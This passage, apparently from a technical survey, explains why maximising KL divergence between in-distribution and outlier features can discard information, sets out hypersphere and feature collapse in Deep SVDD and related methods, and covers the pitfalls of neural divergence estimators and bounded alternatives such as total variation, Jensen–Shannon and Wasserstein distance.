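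A few relevant outliers would break the tie. If 1% of the training outliers are centred at (0, 5) instead of (10, 0), D is about 54.0 nats for the first coordinate alone and 66.7 for both. Nearly all of the difference comes from KL(ID ‖ OOD). In the first coordinate, that 1% has the same distribution as the ID data, so the OOD density is at least a hundredth of the ID density everywhere, and this KL cannot exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. With both coordinates, it is 17.1 nats.

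However, these extra outliers only help with the direction they cover. If Z had a third coordinate on which all the training data looked alike, dropping it would again leave D unchanged. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that labelled anomalies are often unavailable and usually don't represent every way an input can be anomalous. Normal data is assumed to concentrate in a bounded region, and anomalies can lie anywhere outside it. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) likewise rejects the assumption that anomalies resemble one another.

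### Three failures called collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several ways in which features lose information. Three matter here, and they have different causes:

| Failure | What happens to the features | Usual cause | D on the training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of directions | They vary only in directions that separate ID data from the training outliers | Maximising separation from a narrow set of outliers | High |
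| Hypersphere collapse | Every input maps to the same point | Minimising the spread of ID features | Zero |
| Feature collapse | Some OOD inputs get the same features as ID inputs | Training a classifier that doesn't need to tell them apart | High or low, depending on the outliers |

Maximising D cannot by itself cause hypersphere collapse, because a constant feature has D = 0, the lowest possible value. That failure occurs in methods that use only ID data and have no separation term.

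### Hypersphere collapse in Deep SVDD

Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) is the best-known example of such a method. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a network φ to place ID inputs close to a chosen centre c in feature space. An input's distance from c then serves as its anomaly score. The simpler of their two losses, for n training inputs, is

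(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²,

where W stands for all the network's weights, Wₗ for those in layer l, and the second term penalises large weights. The other version also learns a radius R and penalises only the inputs that fall outside the sphere. A parameter ν sets an upper limit on the share of training inputs outside it. Both versions should make the network learn what ID inputs have in common, so that unfamiliar inputs end up farther from the centre.

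Both losses also have a trivial solution. If all the weights are zero, every input produces the same output, c₀. If c equals c₀, every distance is zero and so is the weight penalty, so the loss is at its minimum, but the detector gives every input the same score. Ruff and colleagues named this outcome hypersphere collapse because the sphere's radius shrinks to zero.

To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues restrict the method in three ways. First, they fix the centre c before training, at a point other than c₀. If training could adjust c, it could set the weights to zero and move c to c₀. To choose c, they pre-train the network as the encoder of an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and then average the encoder's outputs on some training data.

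They also remove all bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. Suppose the network has one weight w, so that φ(x) = wx, the centre is 1, and the two training inputs are 1 and 2. Ignoring the weight penalty, the best weight is 0.6. The training inputs then have scores of 0.16 and 0.04, and an unfamiliar input of 10 has a score of 25. If the network also has a bias b, so that φ(x) = wx + b, training can set w = 0 and b = 1. The training loss is then zero, but every other input also has a score of zero.

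The last restriction rules out activation functions with a non-zero upper or lower limit, such as the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. With a weight of 20, the sigmoid turns the inputs 1 and 2 into values within about two billionths of 1. The next layer can use this nearly constant output in place of a bias. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, has no upper limit and a lower limit of zero, so it can't replace a bias in this way.

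Under these restrictions, a network cannot be constant on all possible inputs, but it can still be constant on the inputs it receives. Suppose every input is a histogram whose entries add up to 1. A layer without a bias can add the entries and multiply the total by c, which gives c for every histogram.

Ruff and colleagues tested the method by treating one image class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the simpler version had AUROCs between 88.5% and 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, they ranged from 50.8% for birds to 75.9% for ships. Avoiding collapse therefore didn't guarantee useful features, although no method in the comparison exceeded 53% on birds.

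The restrictions may also hurt performance. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network without biases may learn worse features because biases shift the activations. *MADCluster* (2025) also says that fixing the centre and removing the biases can limit performance. Hypersphere collapse remains a concern, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists it first among Deep SVDD's weaknesses.

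### Preventing hypersphere collapse

Chong and colleagues proposed two penalties that would allow biases and bounded activations again. The first injects noise by adding a linear layer on top of the features and training it to predict several random binary labels for each input, redrawn at every training step. Fitting the labels in any one step requires features that differ between inputs, so the gradients should keep the features from merging. They remove the layer after training.

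The random labels still allow collapse as a solution. No network can predict labels that are independent of its inputs, so the lowest expected loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per label. A constant feature reaches this loss by giving each label a probability of one half. Any protection against collapse must therefore come from random variation between training steps. In the experiments, the label loss did converge to ln 2.

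The second penalty applies when the variance of the features in a training batch, averaged over all components, falls below a threshold. If every component is constant, the average variance is zero and the full penalty applies. The threshold is divided by ten at regular intervals during training, which weakens this protection. The penalty doesn't prevent the loss of directions either. With 128 components, a single component whose variance is 128 times the threshold is enough to avoid the penalty, even if the other 127 are constant.

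In tests, regularised versions of Deep SVDD generally outperformed the standard version. They also beat a leading competitor when the anomalies were photographs with random coloured strokes drawn over them.

Another approach is to penalise a feature map for shrinking volumes. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) uses an invertible network that scales volume by the same factor everywhere. Training it by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the average squared distance from the centre minus the logarithm of that factor. Suppose the data has mean 0 and variance 1, the centre is 0, and the network multiplies each input by a positive number w. The loss is w² − ln w. Without the logarithm, the best w would be zero, but with it the minimum is at w = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the loss goes to infinity as w approaches zero. Training can also inflate the volume factor,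 so the paper adds a prior that keeps it in a reasonable range.

Negative examples rule out collapse more directly. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *HyperCore*, use them to select representative training images. They train one small network per class, which pulls images of that class towards the origin and pushes all others away. For an image at distance r from the origin, let h = √(r² + 1) − 1. The loss is h if the image belongs to the class and −ln(1 − e^(−h)) if it doesn't. For a negative example, the loss is 0.12 at a distance of 3, 5.3 at a distance of 0.1, and infinite at zero. The all-zero network maps every image to the origin, so a single negative example makes its loss infinite. The centre can therefore be the origin, which Ruff and colleagues had to avoid. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* had earlier extended Deep SVDD with labelled anomalies, which it penalises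 for being close to the centre.

But negative examples make the result depend on the training outliers again. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the designer uses the *HyperCore* loss, with the training outliers as negatives, and can only keep or drop each coordinate. Dropping the second coordinate reduces the ID inputs' average squared distance to the centre from 2 to 1 and leaves the training outliers about 10 away. D was the same with or without the second coordinate, but this loss is lower without it because the ID inputs are less spread out. Minimising the loss therefore removes the second coordinate, and the later outliers land among the ID data.

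Using several centres addresses a different limitation, that normal data may form several groups. Ni, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning*, look for anomalous nodes in networks such as social or financial ones. Their method pulls each node's features towards both a global centre and the centre of the node's community. Having several centres doesn't prevent collapse by itself, because they can all move to the same point. Ni and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which falls when the centres point in different directions. If all K centres coincide, this loss equals ln K, or 2.08 for eight communities, so a lower value shows that they have not all merged. Ni and colleagues argue that training keeps the loss below this level, which they say experiments can check.

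This contrastive loss depends only on the directions of the centres. If the global centre is at the origin, dividing every feature by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged and divides the squared distances by a million. In exact arithmetic, this shrinking is harmless because the anomaly scores keep their order. Information is lost when different inputs become identical, which a small sphere alone does not show.

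### OOD inputs with the features of ID inputs

Features can vary widely across ID inputs and still fail to distinguish some OOD inputs from ID ones. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse and counter it with a penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces the problem to classifier training, which can discard much of the input if a few cues are enough to predict the labels. Feature collapse occurred in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats.

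*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates the effect on two interleaved crescents of points, one per class. One of its models applies a Gaussian process to the features of an ordinary network. A Gaussian process normally becomes more uncertain with distance from the training data, but this model was confident even far from both crescents. The Gaussian process measures distance between features, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar point that the network has placed among the training features. Restricting the feature extractor to limit this effect made the model uncertain away from the crescents and between them.

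The later outliers in the two-coordinate example also fit this definition of feature collapse, because they have the same features as ID data once the second coordinate is gone. When the feature map drops the information, the designer can recover it by going back to Z and choosing another map, but when classifier training removes it before Z, as it did for the dogs, no feature map on the frozen network can recover it. Two other kinds of collapse also arise during classifier training: neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards a single point, and domain feature collapse, in which a classifier trained on one domain discards what identifies that domain.

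## What goes wrong when the divergence is estimated from samples

The examples so far assumed that the designer knows the ID and OOD distributions of the feature. In practice the designer has only samples and must estimate the divergence from them. For a single fixed feature, the estimate may be too high or too low. But an optimiser that compares thousands of feature maps and keeps the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick a map whose estimate is too high.

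### A Gaussian fitted to each group

Fitting a Gaussian to each group and applying the KL formula can exaggerate the divergence, as it did in the example with steep exponentials. We can see why from a feature with only two values.

Suppose the feature is 0 for 99% of ID inputs and 1 for 99% of OOD inputs, so it is wrong 1% of the time on each side. The true KL divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 ln 99 ≈ 4.5 nats.

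The fitted Gaussians have means 0.01 and 0.99, and both have variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The formula gives

0.98² / (2 × 0.0099) ≈ 48.5 nats.

The means are nearly ten standard deviations apart, so under the fitted Gaussians an ID input with the value 1 is practically impossible. In the data it happens once in a hundred inputs. The exaggeration gets worse as the feature improves:

| Share wrong on each side | True KL (nats) | Fitted-Gaussian KL (nats) |
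|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 3.56 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 48.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.89 | 498.5 |

An optimiser can raise the fitted-Gaussian estimate while lowering the true divergence, by discarding information. Let Z be Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 on ID data and at 4 on OOD data. Its KL divergence is 8 nats, which the formula gives correctly. Now replace Z with a feature that records only whether Z exceeds 2. The true KL falls by more than half, to 3.6 nats, but the fitted-Gaussian value rises to 20.5.

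More data doesn't correct this error, because it comes from the assumed shape of the distributions. Small samples can also make the estimate of D infinite. With 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, there is a 60% chance that at least one set contains no wrong values, and the fitted variance for that set is then zero.

### Training a critic

A more flexible approach doesn't assume a shape. It trains an auxiliary function, the critic, to estimate KL divergence directly from the samples. Let P be the distribution of the feature on OOD data, with density p, and let Q be its distribution on ID data, with density q. The critic T assigns a number to every feature value. For any T with finite averages,

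KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over OOD and ID data. To see why, multiply q by e^T and divide by E_Q[e^T], so that the result is again a density. Call the new distribution Q_T. The left side of the inequality minus the right side equals KL(P ‖ Q_T), which is never negative. It is zero when Q_T equals P, which happens when T = ln(p/q) + C for some constant C. The largest value of the right side is therefore the KL divergence itself. This is the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) form.

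The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) form removes the logarithm. Since ln a ≤ a/e for every positive a,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Here the only optimal critic is T = ln(p/q) + 1. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) describes how to turn both forms into estimators. A neural network serves as T, sample averages replace E_P and E_Q, and the network is trained to maximise the result. The DV version is called MINE (mutual information neural estimator).

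For the two-valued feature, the best DV critic T outputs ln 99 at the value 1 and −ln 99 at the value 0. Its average on OOD data is 4.5 and the average of e^T on ID data is exactly 1, so the estimate equals the true divergence of 4.5 nats.

When the feature is learned too, training alternates between improving the critic for the current feature map and changing the feature map to raise the critic's estimate. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) describes this scheme for mutual information, which is itself a KL divergence, and warns that neural estimators may not preserve KL's invariance under a change of coordinates. For example, the earlier Gaussian feature has mean 0 on both ID and OOD data, but its standard deviation is 1 on ID data and 2 on OOD data. The true KL(OOD ‖ ID) is 0.807 nats. A critic that can only compute aZ + b estimates zero,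 because the means are equal. If the feature map outputs Z² instead, the same kind of critic estimates the full 0.807 nats. The estimate rises although the divergence hasn't changed, so part of what the optimiser does is fit the feature to the critic.

### Samples that the critic can separate perfectly

A strong critic can instead make the estimate arbitrarily large. Suppose it outputs M on every OOD sample and 0 on every ID sample. The DV estimate is then M − ln 1 = M, and the NWJ estimate is M − 1/e. Nothing in the samples limits M, so both estimates grow for as long as training continues.

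The estimated KL can be arbitrarily large even if the two distributions are identical and the true KL is zero. Two samples from the same Gaussian almost surely share no value, so a flexible enough critic can output M at the points of one sample and 0 at the points of the other. Increasing M then raises the estimate without limit. Evaluating the critic on fresh samples exposes this overfitting, because its high outputs no longer fall on the OOD data.

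Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call the phenomenon train-loss hacking. They study networks that estimate the ratio of two densities, partly for use in outlier detection, and list the usual KL-based losses among those with no lower bound. Capping the network's output does not solve the problem, because the output then tends to stick at the cap. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make the same point about the DV form in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If the critic's outputs must lie between 0 and some maximum, perfect separation gives an estimate equal to that maximum, so raising the cap from 10 to 100 raises the estimate from 10 nats to 100.

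Kato and Teshima's remedy assumes that the true ratio p/q never exceeds some bound R. For any constant C below 1/R, q − Cp is positive everywhere, so one part of the loss cannot be negative for the true distributions. Its estimate from a finite sample can be negative, and they replace such values with zero. With perfectly separated samples, the KL version of their loss is lowest when the estimated ratio on the OOD samples is 1/C. If C is 0.01, the estimated ratio stops at 100 instead of growing without limit. The correction improved outlier detection in their experiments, but the designer has to guess R, and no finite R exists if some OOD features never occur in ID data.

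### Drift and explosion

*Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (Choi and Lee, 2020) shows critics failing on a problem with a known answer. Choi and Lee drew X uniformly from the integers 1 to N and estimated the mutual information between X and itself, which is ln N. This equals the KL divergence between matched pairs (x, x) and pairs of two independent draws. The critic has to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Matched pairs stand in for OOD data and independent pairs for ID data.

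With batches of 100 pairs, both the DV and the NWJ estimates settled near the right value. But the two terms of the DV estimate kept drifting together, because adding a constant to every critic output changes E_P[T] and ln E_Q[e^T] by the same amount. The loss therefore looked converged even though the network was not. The NWJ critic did not drift, because its optimum fixes the constant.

With batches of 32, both estimates diverged, and the NWJ critic's outputs exploded. Choi and Lee attribute this to the second term, which uses independently drawn pairs. Unmatched pairs appear only in this term, so training always lowers the critic's outputs for them. The first term raises the outputs for matched pairs, and the second lowers them only when an independent draw happens to produce a match.

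Batch size matters because matches are rare. If N is 100, a batch of 100 independent pairs contains no match 37% of the time, and a batch of 32 contains none 72% of the time. In a batch with no match, the critic can separate the two kinds of pair perfectly, and nothing in the batch limits how far apart it pushes their outputs. Batches with a match provide little correction in the DV form. Raising all the matched outputs by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and the second by at most as much, so the combined effect of the two terms is never to push those outputs down.

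### Penalising or clipping the critic

Choi and Lee add a penalty to the DV estimate:

E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T] − λ(ln E_Q[e^T] − C*)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and C* is any constant, usually 0. For the true distributions, this has the same maximum as before. The penalty is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise the value above the KL divergence. And the critic T = ln(p/q) + C* is optimal without the penalty and has ln E_Q[e^T] = C*, so its penalty is zero. The other optimal critics, which differ from it by a constant, now score lower. That stops the drift.

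The penalty also limits the explosion. When an independent batch contains a match with a very high output, ln E_Q[e^T] is far above C*, and the penalty pushes it down more strongly the larger the gap. When a batch has no match, the penalty keeps the outputs for unmatched pairs from falling indefinitely. With the penalty, both estimators remained stable at a batch size of 32.

The penalty helped most when training had failed without it. In one test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the critic had to recognise whether two images shared a class, and the true mutual information was ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. The plain NWJ loss gave an estimate of zero and a classification accuracy of 10%, which is chance. With the penalty, the estimate was 1.91 nats and the accuracy 83%. The penalty made little difference for losses that already trained well.

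However, it relies on a supply of fresh samples in which the two groups sometimes overlap. If the critic can separate a fixed set of OOD and ID samples, it can output M on the OOD samples and C* on the ID samples. The penalty is then zero and the estimate is M − C*, which again has no upper bound. A designer with a fixed collection of auxiliary outliers faces this problem.

Song and Ermon had earlier proposed clipping. Their estimator, SMILE, is

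E_P[T] − ln E_Q[clip(e^T, e^(−τ), e^τ)],

where the clip function replaces values below e^(−τ) or above e^τ with the nearer limit. A few ID samples with huge critic outputs can no longer dominate the second average, so the estimate varies less from one batch to the next. In a test with 20-dimensional Gaussians and cubed outputs, SMILE could have nearly a hundred times less variance than NWJ with similar bias.

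Clipping changes the answer even with unlimited data, whereas Choi and Lee's penalty does not. For the two-valued feature with the correct critic, clipping at τ = 1 lowers the average in the second term from 1 to 0.391, which raises the estimate from 4.5 nats to 5.4. With τ = 5 nothing is clipped and the estimate is correct, but a designer who doesn't know the KL divergence can't know that 5 is large enough. Li, She and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Channel Capacity with Neural Mutual Information Estimator*, list the lack of a guideline for choosing τ as the method's main limitation.

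The clipped formula is also unsafe to maximise. A critic that outputs a large constant M everywhere scores M − τ, although it doesn't distinguish the two samples. Song and Ermon avoid this by training the critic separately, as an ordinary classifier of the two samples, and using the clipped formula only to compute the estimate. If the samples are perfectly separable, the classifier's outputs still grow during training, and so does E_P[T], which SMILE leaves unclipped.

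### How much divergence N samples can certify

Even a perfect critic needs a very large sample when the divergence is large. Song and Ermon prove that the average of p/q over n samples from the ID distribution Q has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. This is because the variance of p/q under Q is E_P[p/q] − 1, and E_P[p/q] is at least e^KL by Jensen's inequality.

In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the training outliers lie ten standard deviations from the ID data and the KL divergence is 50 nats. The best critic is T = 10z₁ − 50, for which E_Q[e^T] is exactly 1. Nearly all of that average comes from ID inputs with z₁ near 10, which no realistic sample contains. The largest z₁ among 1,000 ID inputs is typically about 3.2, so the sample average of e^T is close to zero and its logarithm is about −25. The DV estimate is then about 75 nats, which is 50% too high even though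 the critic is exactly right.

McAllester and Stratos show that no estimator can avoid this difficulty without further assumptions. Suppose a method computes a lower bound B on KL(P ‖ Q) from N samples of Q, and B is guaranteed to be valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q. Then B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the method knows P exactly.

The proof uses a distribution Q̃ that is hard to distinguish from Q by sampling. Q̃ is a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Its density is at least p/N everywhere, so KL(P ‖ Q̃) is at most ln N. For N of at least 2, all N draws from the mixture come from Q with probability at least 1/4. If B exceeded ln N with probability above 4δ on samples from Q, it would therefore exceed ln N with probability above δ on samples from Q̃. This would break the guarantee, because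 the true divergence for Q̃ is at most ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the case in which both distributions are known only through n samples each, which is the usual situation in OOD detection.

Suppose one ID photograph in 10,000 has the features of an OOD photograph. KL(OOD ‖ ID) is then at most ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats. A sample of 10,000 ID photographs contains no such photograph 37% of the time, so finding none doesn't show that the divergence exceeds 9.2 nats. Confirming a divergence of 50 nats would take about e^50, or 5 × 10²¹, samples. For KL(ID ‖ OOD), the largest value a sample can confirm depends on the number of outliers. It is 7.5 nats with the 1,763 real photographs that Mondal and colleagues used.

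A reported separation of 50 nats from 10,000 samples may still be correct. If the features are Gaussian, a few hundred samples are enough to estimate their means and variances, and the formula then gives the divergence. But everything above ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats comes from the assumption about the tails. When that assumption was wrong, as with the two-valued feature, the fitted value was 48.5 nats and the true value was 4.5. When a designer compares features, differences above ln N depend on events too rare to appear reliably in the data. Error rates are much easier to measure. With 10,000 ID inputs, a designer can estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

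### Benchmarks and newer estimators

Estimation errors can become large even at modest divergences. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) measured the mean squared error of several estimators on Gaussian data. When the true mutual information was 2 bits (1.4 nats), the error was 0.117 for DV and 0.115 for the clipped estimator SMILE (τ = 5). DV's error rose to 456 at 8 bits and about 10 million at 10 bits (6.9 nats), while SMILE's rose to 0.6 and 1.7. On images with high mutual information, however, NWJ and MINE did better than SMILE.

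MINE also did well when the estimate itself was the objective. In *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation*, Mirkarimi, Rini and Farsad (2022) trained one network to choose the input to a communication channel and another to estimate the information that gets through, and found MINE more reliable than SMILE. This resembles training a feature map and a critic jointly, but they could draw unlimited fresh samples by simulating the channel, and many of their channels limited the power of the input.

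Some recent methods restrict the critic so that its output cannot grow without limit. Foss and Lamperski (2025), in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, use a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the m output weights and keeps each within a limit proportional to 1/m, which bounds the critic's output when the features are bounded. The optimisation problem becomes convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and with T samples the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2) + T^(−1/3). The guarantee requires the log-ratio of the densities to be smooth, and its constants grow exponentially with a measure of roughness that is usually unknown. They tested the method on a truncated Gaussian and a uniform distribution in two and five dimensions, where the true KL is only about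 0.25 and 0.64 nats. It was generally less accurate than the standard method they compared it with.

*Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) keeps the estimated density ratio between two known constants and splits the sample when estimating KL divergence. The constants prevent infinite estimates, but they also cap the KL estimate. *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) replaces the KL loss with one that has a lower bound. Training was stable, but the error in the estimated ratio still rose sharply with the true KL divergence of the data.

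Other methods bridge the gap between distant distributions, known as the density chasm. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists several, including classifiers trained on intermediate distributions and estimators that follow a continuous path from one distribution to the other. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) is of the second type. Between Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, one could insert nine more, centred at 1 to 9 in steps of 1. Each neighbouring pair has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, which is easy to estimate, and the ten log-ratios add up to the full one. However, computing KL(OOD ‖ ID) requires averaging each log-ratio over OOD inputs. The critic for the Gaussians at 0 and 1 must therefore be accurate near 10, where it had no training data. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) describes this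 weakness.

Estimation is more dependable when the divergence is small and depends on few dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) presents a procedure that gives confidence intervals and detects when the critic's architecture is inadequate. A few thousand examples were enough for a reliable estimate on pairs of noisy 784-pixel images that shared only the identity of a handwritten digit. The true mutual information was log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

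Stable estimates can also be too low. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) planted a known signal in synthetic data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, the sizes of the features in two protein models. Three types of critic gave consistent results when retrained from different random starting points, but all recovered much less information than the data contained. A critic given the direction of the signal, which reduced the problem to one dimension, recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of it. In a separate check on real protein features, the same code, data and random seed gave an estimate of −0.06 on one computer and +0.62 on another with a different graphics processor. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend testing both stability and the recovery of a known signal before reporting a result. For OOD detection, the equivalent test is to plant a known separation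 in features of the same dimension, with the same number of samples, and check whether the estimator recovers it.

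## Bounded measures of separation

Some fixes still push ID and OOD features apart but replace KL divergence with another measure. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence have fixed upper limits. Wasserstein distance has no such limit, but it usually stays finite when two distributions don't overlap.

### Three alternatives to KL

As before, P and Q are the distributions of the feature on OOD and ID data, with densities p and q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and Q, and it equals ½∫|p − q|. It reaches its maximum of 1 when P and Q don't overlap.

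Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The density of M is at least p/2 and at least q/2 everywhere, so neither log-ratio can exceed ln 2, and JS is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. JS equals the mutual information between the feature and Y when ID and OOD inputs are equally likely. The two-valued feature from the first section therefore has a JS divergence of 0.102 nats.

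Wasserstein distance (here always Wasserstein-1) is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. If P and Q each put all their mass on a single point, and the two points are a distance t apart, the Wasserstein distance is t.

The table compares the measures on two Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

| Gap between means | KL | Total variation | JS | Wasserstein |
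|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.683 | 0.337 | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.997 | 0.689 | 6 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.693 | 10 |

Total variation determines the best achievable detection rate. Suppose ID and OOD inputs are equally likely and a detector flags every input whose feature falls in a set A. It is right with probability

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

The largest value of P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation, so the best detection rate is ½(1 + total variation). Huang uses this formula to evaluate detectors, taking the total variation between a classifier's confidence levels on ID and OOD inputs. For the three gaps in the table, the best rates are 84.1%, 99.87% and 99.99997%. When the gap grows from 6 to 10, KL nearly triples, but the best rate rises by only 0.13 percentage points.

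### What a bound cures

With a bounded measure, the objective is always finite. In the earlier brightness example, KL was infinite for every positive shift s between ID and OOD photographs. Total variation is 0.01 at s = 0.01, 0.5 at s = 0.5 and 1 at s = 2, so it rises with the AUROC.

A bound also makes the objective less sensitive to rare outliers. If a share ε of the OOD inputs changes, total variation changes by at most ε. In the earlier example, a single OOD input in a million made KL higher for the useless feature B than for the moderately useful feature A. Total variation is 0.25 for A and 0.000001 for B, so maximising it selects A. Wasserstein distance increases with an outlier's distance, but only in proportion. Moving one Gaussian OOD input in a million to around 20,000 raises KL to about 200 nats but Wasserstein distance to only 0.02.

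*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with JS because maximising KL rewards unlimited growth. The method splits a speech signal into frequency components and turns the whole signal and each component into a probability vector. Training pushes the components' vectors apart and pulls each one towards the vector of the whole signal. It stops pushing them apart once they put their probability on entirely different dimensions, where JS reaches its maximum of ln 2. The method still uses KL for a term that training minimises, where the lack of an upper limit does no harm.

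The method's separation loss is essentially the negative logarithm of JS. It becomes infinite if all the vectors coincide, which rules out that form of collapse. The pull of the components towards the whole signal also opposes their separation. If two components are ln 2 apart, their divergences from the whole signal must add up to at least half of that, 0.347 nats. However, the method separates parts of a signal rather than ID from OOD data, so its results don't show whether JS improves detection.

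### What a bound leaves

Like KL, total variation and JS obey the data-processing inequality, so the unchanged network feature still attains the maximum, as does every invertible transformation of it. Adding noise of fixed size can still prevent any feature from attaining the maximum. In the earlier example with Z̃ = WZ + noise, total variation is 0.276 at W = 1 and 0.381 at W = 10. It approaches 0.383 as W grows but never reaches it, so there is still no best W.

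Total variation even adds ties that KL and JS don't have when they are finite. When s = 0.01 in the brightness example, a feature that records only whether brightness exceeds 1 has the same total variation as brightness, 0.01. JS is lower for the simpler feature, at 0.0035 nats compared with 0.0069 for brightness, because the simpler feature loses information.

Maximising a bounded objective can still discard information needed at deployment. In the two-coordinate example, dropping the second coordinate leaves total variation, JS and KL unchanged on the training outliers, although only that coordinate reveals the later outliers. The bound does weaken the incentive to drop it when the feature must be a single number. Moving from the diagonal feature to the first coordinate raises KL from 25 to 50 nats but total variation only from 0.9996 to 0.9999994, so a modest reward for keeping information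 could outweigh the gain in total variation.

### Fading gradients

Total variation is nearly flat once the distributions barely overlap. For the Gaussians in the table, its slope with respect to the gap is 0.24 at a gap of 2, 0.0044 at 6 and 0.0000015 at 10. The slope of KL at the same gaps is 2, 6 and 10.

A flat objective does little harm if the distributions are separate, because the detector already works on those outliers. But training uses samples, which a flexible critic can separate perfectly even if the distributions are identical. The estimated KL then grows without limit, whereas the estimated total variation is 1, its maximum. Every feature map therefore gets the same score from the start, and the optimiser has no direction in which to improve.

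Arjovsky and Bottou prove a version of this for GANs. If the real and generated distributions don't overlap, there is a perfect discriminator that is constant around each of them, so the slope that the generator learns from is zero there. If the discriminator is within ε of perfect, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how much the generated images change with the generator's parameters. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the discriminator approaches perfect. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) observed the same saturation in training. Their estimate of JS often stayed close to ln 2 whether the generated images were good or meaningless.

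### Limiting the critic's slope

The remedy in *Wasserstein GAN* is to limit how steep the critic may be. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both the largest value of

E_P[f] − E_Q[f]

over a set of critics f, where E_P and E_Q are averages over OOD and ID data. Allowing every critic with outputs between −½ and ½ gives total variation. Allowing every 1-Lipschitz critic, whose output changes by at most the distance between two feature values, gives Wasserstein distance.

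Suppose all ID features equal 0 and all OOD features equal t. The best critic for total variation outputs −½ at 0 and ½ at t, and it can be flat around both points. The best 1-Lipschitz critic is f(z) = z, whose slope is 1 everywhere, so its gradient gives the direction in which to move the OOD features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same example to show that JS jumps to its maximum as soon as the two points differ, while Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to t.

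The slope limit also reduces overfitting. For two samples of 1,000 values from the same one-dimensional Gaussian, a flexible critic for total variation can give a separation of 1, while the Wasserstein distance between the samples is typically about 0.06. In hundreds of dimensions, though, the error in the Wasserstein distance shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows.

The benefit comes from the Lipschitz constraint, which limits the critic's slope, rather than from Wasserstein distance itself. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) shows that a weaker constraint can give the same Wasserstein distance without a useful gradient. With the full Lipschitz constraint, a broad family of GAN objectives gives each generated sample a gradient that is either zero or points towards some real sample.

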